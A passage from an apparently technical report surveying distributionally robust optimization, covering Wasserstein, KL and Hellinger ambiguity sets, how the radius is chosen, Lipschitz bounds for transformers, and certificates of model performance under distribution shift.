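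The type-∞ ball excludes any Q in which some fraction of inputs, however small, lies farther than r from the support of P. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) notes that a type-∞ ball around a finite sample contains only distributions with bounded support, so it excludes a normal distribution however large the radius. The paper also describes the type-1 ball as too conservative, because it limits only the average distance moved, which can be the same for many small moves and a few extreme ones.

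The Lévy–Prokhorov ball combines the two kinds of change by letting a share r of the probability go anywhere and the rest move by at most r. By the formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey, the worst-case failure rate is 10% when r = 0.1 and d = 5, because the tenth of the probability that can go anywhere can all land in the failure region.

All these results take d as known, but tests on data from P cannot measure it, because they show only that the system works at the points tested. One way to get a lower bound on d is to use a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a system fails when an internal score reaches a threshold, and the score at every training point is at least 5 below it. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, d is at least 5. If the constant is 10, d may be as small as 0.5, and the bound at r = 0.1 rises from 2% to 20%.

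### Spikes and smooth tails

Total variation and reversed KL balls also admit new outcomes, so the case for Wasserstein balls depends partly on whether they admit more plausible ones. Gao and Kleywegt compared Wasserstein and reversed KL balls on a simulated version of the shop's problem. Demand ranges from 0 to 100 units, and each unsold or missing unit costs the seller 1. They drew samples of 50 or 500 demands from either a binomial distribution centred on 50 or a geometric distribution, in which low demand is the most common. They built both balls around each sample, choosing each radius so that the ball would include the true distribution with more than 95% probability.

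For the binomial data, the worst-case distribution in the reversed KL ball had a large spike at 100 units, the highest demand allowed, separate from the rest of the distribution. The spike was especially large with 50 records. The Wasserstein worst case had one peak at low demand and another at high demand, with smooth tails. For the geometric data, the reversed KL worst case again had spikes at the boundary, while the Wasserstein worst case had a smooth, heavy tail.

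The spike arises because reversed KL divergence does not depend on how extreme a new outcome is, so the adversary puts any new probability on the worst outcome available. The result therefore depends heavily on the upper limit the modeller sets. In a type-1 ball, by contrast, moving probability from 60 to 100 uses 40 units of distance per unit of probability.

Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the Wasserstein worst case is more realistic, but their test supports this only in part. They judge realism by the shape of the histograms, and they test only two simple distributions and one competing divergence. With the type-1 distance, every unit of movement away from the stock level adds the same cost, so many distributions tie for the worst. Some of these also have a spike at 100, so the smooth shape depends on which solution the software returns. The ball still limits the size of such a spike, and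 the limit is stricter when the boundary is farther away.

### The choice of ground metric

A radius is meaningful only after the user chooses a ground metric. Multiplying all distances by ten multiplies both r and d by ten and leaves r/d unchanged, so a radius of 0.1 does not by itself indicate the size of a shift. The metric also determines which shifts count as small. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about preference training for language models, warning that the transport cost may not reflect what people regard as similar.

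The simplest metric puts any two different outcomes at distance 1. Gao and Kleywegt note that under this metric the Wasserstein distance equals total variation and loses the advantage of accounting for which outcomes are close together. *TPO* (2026), a method for training language models on human preferences, uses this metric for shifts between groups in the data because the groups "have no natural geometry".

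Several distances could be used for text. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the usual Lipschitz constant does not apply directly to text, and describes the Levenshtein distance as a substitute. This distance counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is a proper metric but a poor guide to consequences. "Do not delete the files" is one character away from "Do now delete the files", and much farther from "Leave the files alone". In code, a command that deletes the folder ./data is one character away from a command that deletes /data.

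Guarantees under this metric also weaken quickly in practice. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) verified 38.80% accuracy on a set of news articles against any change of one character, and 13.93% against any change of two.

The main alternative measures distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text. *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models from existing data, compares whole prompt-response pairs this way. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) compares individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model processes, using the model's own embeddings. Its reasoning is that tokens with similar roles tend to have similar embeddings.

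Embeddings can capture a paraphrase that shares few characters with the original, but a guarantee based on them depends on the network that produced them. If that network gives a harmless request and a dangerous one the same embedding, the distance between them is zero, and even a ball of radius zero lets the adversary replace one with the other. Neither *OTROPE* nor the decoding method uses its metric to certify safety, so such a mistake matters less for them than it would for a certificate.

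There is even less basis for choosing a metric on an agent's actions. A useful one would have to specify how far reading a file is from deleting it, and perhaps how far one set of tools is from another.

### Lipschitz constants of large networks

Even with an agreed metric, the bound L·r requires a value for L. The exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is computationally hard to find, so researchers compute upper bounds on it. The simplest method bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results, so the total grows exponentially with depth. If each of forty layers can double a difference between inputs, the bound is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, even if the whole network never amplifies an actual difference by close to that much.

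Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use self-attention layers to combine information from different parts of a text. These layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the constant grows without bound as the inputs get larger, so all existing upper bounds apply only to a bounded set of inputs.

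In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the network so that it has a finite Lipschitz bound. They rescaled the attention layers, replaced the usual connections between layers with weighted averages, removed the normalization layers, and limited the size of the weights after every training step. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters this way to predict the next token of internet text.

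| Limit on the size of the weights | Proved Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the standard model's accuracy. Matching the standard model took four times as much training data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. If a loss had that Lipschitz constant, L·r would stay below 0.1 only for a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶⁵. A bound this large is mathematically valid but useless as a guarantee about deployment.

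The true constant may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose, because the largest internal value they observed in the 10²⁶⁴ model, over 393,000 tokens, was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. This evidence is indirect, since small internal values do not prove that the output changes slowly. Tighter methods of calculation exist, which Newhouse and colleagues leave to future work.

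Smaller networks did much better. Newhouse and colleagues trained a simple network with a bound of 15.2 on a standard set of small images. It matched the roughly 45% accuracy of a network with a bound of 7,618.8 and resisted adversarial changes better. A transformer with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Keeping the bound low is harder in deeper networks, because it rises rapidly with each layer unless the weights stay within the strictest limit.

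The metric behind these transformer bounds is also coarse. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference at any one token position, and they limit the size of each token's embedding to 1. Any two texts of the same length are therefore at most 2 apart, and replacing a single word can move a text as far as replacing every word. A type-1 ball of radius 0.1 then contains every distribution obtained by replacing 5% of the texts with arbitrary others of the same length.

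## How the radius is chosen

A radius can cover the gap between the sample and P, the gap between P and Q, or both. Statistical theory gives a radius for the first gap, which depends only on P and the sample size. The second gap depends on events after training, so covering it requires an assumption about the future.

### A ball that contains P

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a radius for the case in which nothing shifts. They centre a type-1 Wasserstein ball on n examples from P and ask how large it must be to contain P with probability at least 1 − β. They start from an existing theorem on how quickly samples approach the distribution they come from. For data with d dimensions and any r up to 1, it gives:

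probability that P lies farther than r from the sample ≤ c₁·exp(−c₂·n·r^max(d,2))

The theorem requires P to have light tails, and a slightly more complicated inequality applies when d is exactly 2. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails. Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for r gives the radius:

r = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂·n) )^(1/max(d,2))

Raising the confidence level increases the radius only slightly, because β appears only inside a logarithm. Halving the radius requires n to grow by a factor of 2^max(d,2), which is 4 in one dimension, 1,024 in ten and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, in a hundred. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

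If n points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each accounts for a volume of 1/n, so neighbouring points are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. A million points in 100 dimensions are still about 0.87 apart. If P covers the cube smoothly, almost all its probability lies far from every recorded example, and the transport plan has to move it that distance.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula in practice. The constants from the proof are so conservative that the probability of the ball missing P is much lower than β. The worst-case risk can also remain a valid bound when P lies outside the ball. The formula also gives the same radius for every sample of a given size.

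They recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. Bootstrapping resamples the recorded data with replacement to estimate how much results vary between samples. Cross-validation trains with several radii on part of the data and keeps the radius that performs best on the rest. The held-out part also comes from P, so cross-validation can favor a larger radius because it reduces overfitting, but not because it protects against a shift.

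Simulation is another option if the developers can name a family of distributions that contains P. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) generate many samples from each of many distributions in such a family. For each distribution, they find the distance from it within which the desired share of its samples lie, and use the largest of these distances as the radius. Their example places fire stations in a city 10 units long and 1 unit wide. With 100 recorded incidents and a confidence level of 70%, the radius is 0.319. The family contains mixtures of three uniform distributions, with each weight within 0.1 of one third, so the radius is valid only if the true distribution of incidents has that form.

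### Smaller balls for a single decision

These balls are large because they must contain all of P, although most decisions depend on much less. If the loss is linear in the data, for example, the risk depends only on the mean, and the error of a sample mean in any one direction shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the data.

Li and colleagues review several later results that also allow a smaller radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-workers proved that a radius of order 1/√n is enough for structured problems such as linear models. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy required the ball to contain only some distribution with the same optimal decision as P, rather than P itself. This also gives a radius of order 1/√n, but their confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of large samples. Lam showed that suitably calibrated f-divergence balls around the sample recover classical large-sample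 guarantees. Gao obtained finite-sample guarantees that do not deteriorate with dimension.

If the radius is of order 1/√n, halving it takes four times as much data in any dimension. But such a radius is fitted to one optimization problem. As Papagoudis and Boskos note, the resulting set need not contain the true distribution with the stated confidence, so it may not suit someone who wants to solve several problems with the same data.

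### Why these radii do not cover a shift

Both kinds of radius tend to zero as the sample grows, so they guard against overfitting but not against shift, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose the shop sets its radius to 5/√n, where n is the number of recorded days. After 100 days the radius is 0.5, larger than the shift of 0.4 in the earlier example. After 10,000 days it is 0.05, so Q lies far outside the ball and the guarantee no longer covers it, even though the extra records have improved the estimate of P.

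The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the two gaps can simply be added:

distance from the sample to Q ≤ distance from the sample to P + distance from P to Q

With an allowance of ε_n for sampling error and s for shift, a radius of ε_n + s covers both. Only ε_n shrinks as data accumulate. The methods below are ways to choose s, or its counterpart for other distances.

### The smallest group to protect

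For balls that reweight the data, developers can choose the radius by deciding the smallest group that the model must serve. To include a group that makes up a share α of P, the ball needs a density-ratio cap of 1/α, a chi-squared radius of 1/α − 1 or a KL radius of log(1/α).

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tests its method on a standard collection of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Protecting that group requires a density-ratio cap of 86, a chi-squared radius of 85 or a KL radius of 4.45. With the density-ratio cap, the bound is the average loss over the 56 hardest images of any kind, so it can be very pessimistic if the labels contain mistakes. The paper also uses a dataset of coloured digits in which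 a quarter of the labels are wrong by design, so even a model that had learned the digits perfectly would have a very high loss on its hardest examples.

Group DRO, which Sagawa and co-workers introduced in 2020, avoids this problem by using group labels. It minimizes the highest average loss among the groups. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the group distributions, including mixtures far from P, so it needs no radius.

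Both approaches assume that deployment changes only the mix of situations. Group DRO also assumes that each group looks the same as it did in training.

### Distances between past periods or sites

A developer with records from several years could base s on past shifts by measuring the Wasserstein distance between each year's data and the next year's, and setting s to the largest value. If the coming change is exchangeable with k earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the k + 1 changes is equally likely, the probability that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(k + 1). Nine past changes are therefore enough for 90% confidence, and ninety-nine are needed for 99%. Exchangeability is a strong assumption, and it fails if the next change has a cause that was absent before.

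The measurements also contain sampling error. Two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart, and in high dimensions this distance shrinks very slowly as the samples grow. The data may therefore appear to have shifted even when the distribution has not changed.

A similar question arises when data come from several sites. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) describe a small hospital that supplements its few records with those of a large medical centre, whose patients are different. They build a ball around each source, whose radius reflects how far that source may be from the target population, and keep only the distributions that lie in every ball. This intersection leads to less cautious decisions than a single set large enough to enclose all the sources.

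This method assumes that every radius is large enough. If each of five balls contains the target with probability 95%, all five are guaranteed to contain it only with probability at least 75%. Data can sometimes show that the radii are too small. For example, if the two hospitals' distributions are 3 apart, radii of 1 and 1.5 cannot both be large enough, because no distribution lies that close to both. However, the distance between the hospitals cannot show that the radii are large enough, because the target may lie far from both.

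Intersections also take a lot of computation. For Wasserstein balls, the known exact methods list every combination of one example from each source, so five sources with 100 examples each give ten billion combinations. Şen and colleagues replace the exact calculation with upper bounds on the worst-case risk that take much less computation.

### Splits of the training data that imitate a shift

Developers with data from only one period and place can create an artificial shift by dividing the training data unevenly. Jo and colleagues use this approach to extend Group DRO to changes within groups. They place a type-∞ Wasserstein ball around each group's distribution and measure distances in the network's internal representation of the images. The radius is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group, so waterbirds on land get a radius about eight times that of the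 3,498 landbirds on land. This scaling resembles an allowance for sampling error, but it determines only the relative sizes of the balls.

Jo and colleagues choose the overall scale by splitting the images within each group. They arrange each group's images along a line using t-SNE, which places similar images close together. Among waterbirds on land, for example, one end of the line contains mostly birds with longer beaks and the other mostly birds with shorter ones. They hold out the first fifth of each line, train on the rest, and then do the same with the last fifth. They keep the scale that gives the highest accuracy on held-out images from the minority group.

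Choosing the radius this way assumes that the future shift will resemble differences within the training data, in kind and size. Jo and colleagues tested the method on a shift that breaks this assumption. They used a set of celebrity photographs in which the smallest group was blond men. None of these men wore glasses in the modified training set and all of them did in the modified test set, so no held-out fifth could reproduce the change. Accuracy on the worst group was 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for Group DRO and 90.4% for the same method on the original data. The radius chosen from the splits therefore helped with a shift absent from them, but much of the loss in accuracy remained.

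### Radii that would have worked in the past

Developers of a system that makes repeated forecasts can use its past errors to set a radius that would have been large enough in a chosen share of past cases. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for power outages recorded by an electric utility in Indianapolis. Their starting model uses data from 2014 to 2016 to predict how long outages last, up to a limit of 48 hours. From January 2017, they make new decisions every month and rescale the radius to aim for 90% coverage over the preceding twelve months. This assumes that the coming month will resemble the past year, so the radius could be too small for a stormy month after a calm year.

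Their theorem requires more than this rule of thumb. It assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from a single distribution, which is also the distribution of future cases. Under that assumption, the following radius covers the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α:

r = (range of outcomes) × ( e_n + √( log(4/α) / (2m) ) )

Zhou and colleagues use n calibration cases to estimate a correction to the forecasts. Here e_n bounds the error in that correction, and m is the number of outcomes they simulate from the forecast. For outages of up to 48 hours, a confidence level of 90% and 1,000 simulated outcomes, the second term alone adds about two hours. Both terms shrink to zero as n and m grow, so the theorem covers errors in the forecasting model but not a change after calibration.

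The correction to the forecasts matters because a wrong model limits how small the radius can be. If a fitted model converges to a distribution at a distance of 3 from the truth, no ball around it with a radius well below 3 can be valid, however large the sample. This happens, for example, when developers fit a normal distribution to heavy-tailed data. Zhou and colleagues compare the predicted probabilities with what happened and use the differences to move the centre of the ball and reshape it. With enough calibration data, this removes the limit.

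A radius that worked in the past may not work later. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a network to choose a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 US stocks. The radius was meant to exceed the forecast error on 90% of days, but it did so on only 75.5% of the 515 later test days.

Guo attributes the shortfall to a penalty on large radii and to a selection procedure that considered investment results as well as coverage. The first explanation looks doubtful, because coverage was still 75.3% when Guo removed the penalty. Removing a final stage of training on investment results did not help either, with coverage at 75.0%. The cause may be the selection procedure, overfitting or a change in the market. For users who need strict coverage, Guo suggests split conformal calibration, which adjusts the radius on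 held-out cases. Its standard guarantee again assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable.

Guo's measure of coverage also differs from the condition in a DRO guarantee, which is that Q lies in the ball. Each day produces only one set of returns from Q, and whether those returns fall within the radius does not establish whether Q itself lies in the ball.

### When the radius is too small or too large

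Most theory before Li and colleagues bounded either the risk under P or the worst-case risk over the ball. Their theorem instead concerns the risk under a particular Q, whether or not Q is in the ball. They compare the decision that DRO chooses with the best possible decision for Q, and bound the difference by four terms:

excess risk under Q ≤ L·D(r) + Λ(r) + (J_P − J_Q) + S_n

- D(r) is the distance left uncovered, from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball. For a type-1 ball around P it is W₁(Q, P) − r, or zero once the ball contains Q. L is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every available decision.
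- Λ(r) is the price of robustness. It measures how much the risk of the best decision for P can rise within the ball, so it grows with r.
- J_P and J_Q are the lowest achievable risks under P and Q. Their difference does not depend on the method or the radius.
- S_n is the sampling error. It shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on the radius.

The theorem assumes that both the outcomes and the losses are bounded. For ordinary training, which uses no ball, the corresponding bound has L·W₁(Q, P) in place of the first two terms. Raising r by one unit lowers L·D(r) by L until the ball reaches Q, while Λ(r) rises by at most L. A radius smaller than W₁(Q, P) leaves part of the shift uncovered, and increasing the radius beyond W₁(Q, P) can raise the bound but cannot lower it.

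The best decision for P satisfies the same bound without any robust optimization. Its risk is at most J_P + Λ(r) at the distribution in the ball nearest to Q, and moving from there to Q adds at most L·D(r). The theorem therefore does not prove that DRO does better than ordinary training, and any advantage has to come from features of the particular problem.

In some problems, the radius doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a seller loses money on each unsold item and more on each missing item, and demand has no upper limit. In a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r, the adversary adds r times the cost of a missing item to the risk of every stock level, so the best stock level is the same for every radius. Li and colleagues cite this result from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and restrict their simulated balls to normal distributions with different means.

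Li and colleagues simulated a seller that stocks two products, each with an average demand of 50. Each missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. They drew 500 random directions for the shift and set the radius to its true size. As the shift grew, DRO tended to do better than ordinary training, but even with the correct radius it did not do better in every direction. It stocked more of the second product, which helped if demand for that product rose but could hurt if demand for the first rose instead.

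Li and colleagues also varied the radius in a simulation of ten stores that order stock in advance and can later transfer it or place emergency orders. Average demand rose by a fixed amount that the planner had to guess. When the guess was too low, DRO generally cost less than ordinary training, which ordered too little. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, compared with 30 for an emergency order, DRO stocked so much that later costs were already close to zero. Larger radii only added unnecessary stock, and DRO cost substantially more than ordinary training. At 20 per unit, DRO increased its orders by less, and the extra cost of guessing too high was smaller.

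### A target loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long and co-workers proposed in 2023, replaces the radius with a target loss τ. It looks for the decision with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q:

risk under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from the sample to Q)

The number k is the fragility of the decision. A higher target allows a worse result on the training data in exchange for lower fragility. The target must be at least the lowest average loss achievable on the sample, since otherwise no decision meets the condition at distance zero. The guarantee covers shifts of any size, but it weakens in proportion to the shift.

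An example from Li and colleagues shows how robust satisficing differs from DRO. The loss is |1 − x·z|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and z = 1 in every training example. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which has a loss of zero. In a type-1 ball of radius r, the worst-case risk is 1 − x + x·r, so DRO also chooses x = 1 when r is below 1 and switches to x = 0 when r is above 1. With a target of 0.6, robust satisficing chooses x = 0.4 and has a fragility of 0.4. The table shows the losses if every z in deployment moves to a new value.

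| Value of z in deployment | Loss with ordinary training, or DRO with r below 1 | Loss with robust satisficing, target 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Robust satisficing does worse without a shift and after a small downward one, but much better after a large upward one.

Li and colleagues derive a bound for robust satisficing in which k·W₁(Q, P) replaces L·D(r) and the extra loss allowed on the training data replaces Λ(r). If the ball does not reach Q, the shift term for DRO is L·(W₁(Q, P) − r). Robust satisficing has the smaller shift term when:

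r / W₁(Q, P) ≤ 1 − k/L

If k is 40% of L, for example, this happens when the planner's radius is at most 60% of the true distance. Robust satisficing can therefore be the better choice when the planner knows the direction of a shift but badly underestimates its size. In that case, Li and colleagues set the target τ to the loss the ordinary decision would have under the planner's guess at Q. This target reflects the one distribution the planner expects, whereas DRO prepares for the worst distribution at the guessed distance.

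If the planner knows only the size of the shift, DRO has an advantage over robust satisficing. The planner can set the radius to that size so that the ball contains Q, which removes the shift term for DRO but not for robust satisficing. In the simulation with 500 random directions, robust satisficing did worse overall than DRO and even worse than ordinary training.

When the direction of the shift was known, the results were mixed. Li and colleagues simulated a shift of 16 units and let the planner guess anything from a third to four times that size. Robust satisficing could beat DRO when demand rose mainly for the second product and the guess was far too low. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust satisficing quickly got worse as the guess increased. In the simulation with ten stores, robust satisficing cost less than DRO when the planner greatly underestimated the shift,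 but it could cost more than ordinary training when the planner overestimated it.

A target loss is easier to discuss with a manager than a Wasserstein radius, but the guarantee gives a numerical bound on deployment risk only if someone supplies the size of the shift, measured as the distance to Q. The guarantee also depends on the same ground metric as a Wasserstein ball.

### Why training data cannot justify a radius

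Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless". For example, a classifier with two labels might be deployed on data that match the training distribution P, or on data where the correct label for every input is reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so any training method produces the same model. If that model misclassifies 5% of inputs in the first case, it misclassifies 95% in the second. No model can have an error rate below 50% in both.

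The same argument applies to the radius. Any rule that calculates r from the training data gives the same value in both futures. If r is smaller than the distance to the second future, the guarantee does not cover that future. If r is large enough to cover every possible future, only the worst outcome matters, as in classical robust optimization. Data from earlier deployments can help, but only with a further assumption about how past shifts relate to the next one.

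Sutter and colleagues therefore ask the user for partial knowledge about Q. In one of their examples, elderly men are overrepresented in a medical study, but the researchers know that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. In another, a recession is likely to reduce demand by at least a certain percentage. They then choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from P among all those that fit this knowledge.

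For the shop, suppose the owner knows only that average demand will rise from 1.7 to 2.1 units. The distribution closest to P with that average is an exponential tilting of P by demand instead of by the loss. It gives one, two and three units probabilities of 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39, very close to the actual probabilities under Q of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimated risk is 0.39, compared with a true risk of 0.40. Using the correct average, which came from outside the data, moves the centre of the ball almost all the way from P to Q. Sutter and colleagues then add a ball around the new centre, with a radius that covers only sampling error.

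Even this method assumes more than the known average, because many distributions have an average of 2.1. Choosing the closest one is justified by a theorem about samples from P whose average matches the new information by chance. A recession is not a chance fluctuation in the old demand, so the theorem does not show that the closest distribution is the right one. The method also gives zero probability to any outcome that P excludes, such as the ten-unit orders in the earlier example.

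Developers can calculate the largest radius at which a certificate still meets a safety requirement, or the smallest shift that a statistical test would detect, but neither number is an estimate of how far Q will be from P. Someone who knows the setting has to assume a radius for the shift, based on, for example, who the new users will be or how much a sensor can drift.

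## Certificates computed for trained networks

Researchers can calculate the certificate's bound C(r) for a single network at every radius r, so they don't have to choose a radius first. The resulting curve is useful only if it rises slowly enough. Methods for computing it differ mainly in the information they require about the network.

### A bound from test error alone

Weber and colleagues treat the network as a black box. Their bound needs only a ceiling M on the loss, together with the mean μ and variance σ² of the loss under P. It covers a Hellinger ball, whose geometry makes the proof possible. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the inner product of the vectors for P and Q is 1 − H². The Hellinger distance therefore fixes the angle between them. Average losses are inner products too, and the whole collection has to be geometrically consistent,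 which limits how far the average loss can move between P and Q. For a ball of radius r:

worst-case risk ≤ μ + 2σ(1 − r²)·√(r²(2 − r²)) + r²(2 − r²)·( M − μ − σ²/(M − μ) )

When the risk is an error rate, its value e under P determines both the mean and the variance of the loss, and the bound becomes:

worst-case error ≤ e + 2(1 − r²)·√(r²(2 − r²)·e(1 − e)) + r²(2 − r²)·(1 − 2e)

A classifier with a 10% error rate has a certified error of 20% at radius 0.1, 32% at 0.2 and 75% at 0.5. Each figure is the exact worst case within the ball of that radius, because an adversary can reach it by making the classifier's existing errors more common.

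The formula holds only while r² is at most 1 − √e, which is a radius of 0.83 in this example. From that radius on, the ball contains a distribution made up entirely of the classifier's errors, so no valid bound below 100% exists. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, object that the threshold limits the method to small shifts, but the method is limited more by how steeply the bound rises before the threshold.

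### Large networks, label shifts and coloured digits

Because the method needs only a list of test losses, it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it to two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and a smaller network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also certified two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences. Their certificates were the first at ImageNet scale to give a bound better than the trivial maximum. Each holds with 99% probability over the draw of the test sample. At that confidence level, small samples loosen the bound. With the 2,000 Yelp reviews, the inequality they use for the mean allows a sampling error of 3.6 percentage points before any shift.

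Weber and colleagues tested how loose the bounds are by generating 100,000 random changes to the class frequencies in CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They thinned out some classes, removed others and added classes absent from training. The measured losses stayed within the certified limits, as the theorem requires, but with a clear gap between the two. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the bounds must also cover the many shifts in a Hellinger ball that don't involve class frequencies.

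The second cause can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate on ten equally common classes, and one class disappears. The Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the certified error is 36%, but removing a tenth of the data can raise the error rate to at most 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%.

A test with coloured digits gave much tighter results. In the training data, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and a network was trained to classify digits into these two groups. It learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training distribution and failed when Weber and colleagues swapped the colours. They then mixed the original and colour-swapped data in varying proportions. Since no image belongs to both sets, a mixture with a share γ of the original data lies at a Hellinger distance of √(1 − √γ) from P. The certificate followed the measured error closely across these mixtures.

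### What the bound implies for new material

The coloured digits are an example of a more general case. Let the novel share ν be the fraction of deployment that lies outside the support of P, and suppose the rest still looks like P. Then Q is a contamination of P, (1 − ν)P + νR, in which R has no outcome in common with P. The following derivation is made here, from Weber and colleagues' published theorem:

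1. On familiar outcomes, q(z) = (1 − ν)p(z). On new ones, p(z) = 0. The sum of √(p(z)q(z)) over all outcomes is therefore √(1 − ν).
2. This sum equals 1 − H², so the smallest ball that contains Q has 1 − r² = √(1 − ν).
3. It follows that r²(2 − r²) = 1 − (1 − r²)² = ν.
4. Substituting both expressions into the bound for the error rate gives:

certified error = e + 2√(ν(1 − ν)e(1 − e)) + ν(1 − 2e)

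If a network makes no errors under P, its certified error is ν, which is the error it would have if it failed on everything new. The certificate was so tight for the coloured digits because the network did fail on all the new images. A network that had learned the shapes of the digits would have received the same certificate, because it would also have made no errors under P.

If the system makes errors under P, the bound is looser. The true worst-case error for the mixture is (1 − ν)e + ν, the same as for the contamination set. The table gives the certified error, with the true worst case in brackets.

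| Novel share | No errors under P | 1% errors under P | 10% errors under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% (0.1%) | 1.7% (1.1%) | 12.0% (10.1%) |
| 1% | 1% (1%) | 4.0% (2.0%) | 16.8% (10.9%) |
| 2% | 2% (2%) | 5.7% (3.0%) | 20.0% (11.8%) |
| 10% | 10% (10%) | 16.8% (10.9%) | 36.0% (19.0%) |

At an error rate of 10% and a novel share of 2%, the certificate allows for 8.2 percentage points more error than the mixture can produce. This is because a Hellinger ball just large enough to include a mixture with 2% new material also includes a distribution with no new material in which the classifier's existing errors are twice as common. If the shift is known to consist of new material, total variation gives a tighter bound. The distance is then ν, and the bound e + ν is 12%.

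Neither bound is useful when failures must be very rare. Even if a system never failed under P, neither bound could certify a failure rate below one in a million unless less than a millionth of deployment cases were new. A tighter bound on failures in new cases requires some information about how the network behaves on them.

### Certificates from smoothness

Smoothness is one source of such information. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a Wasserstein ball in which the radius r limits the average squared distance that the data move. Their certificate has the form of the pricing formula for Wasserstein balls, plus a term ε_n for sampling error:

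worst-case risk ≤ λr + the average over examples z′ of max over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ·d(z, z′)² ) + ε_n

The bound is valid for any penalty weight λ, but computing it requires finding a maximum for each example. For networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, this is NP-hard because the units have a sharp bend. Sinha and colleagues use smooth units instead. If λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, and the expression has a single peak that simple hill-climbing finds. A large λ gives a tight bound only at a small radius, so the method proves what they call small to moderate robustness.

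Sinha and colleagues tested their certificate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a small network with more than 99% accuracy. The penalty they chose gave a single peak for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the search was not guaranteed to find the maximum. The certificate was close to the worst loss they could produce on test images, at least near the radius used in training. But their graph omits the term ε_n, which depends on the complexity of the whole class of networks, and they concede that this term may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. Centring the ball on the test images avoids the term but gives no guarantee about P.

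Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with the one from Sinha and colleagues and with a simpler one based on the network's Lipschitz constant. To know the size of a shift in both Hellinger and Wasserstein distance, they drew artificial data from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and moved every point by the same vector. The certificate from Sinha and colleagues soon became useless as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates also loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate barely changed.

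The comparison is fair to the networks but favors the Hellinger distance, because Gaussian data overlap with a shifted copy of themselves. For a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift gives a distance of almost 1, and the certificate is vacuous. Slightly brightening every photograph in a collection could have the same effect, even though the Wasserstein distance would be small.

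### Certificates for randomized inputs

Kumar and colleagues randomize the network's input so that they don't need its Lipschitz constant. Their model applies a random transformation to each image, such as a change of colour balance, and then classifies the result. Two images that differ only slightly in colour produce almost the same distribution of randomized images, so the classifier's accuracy on them must be almost the same for any network.

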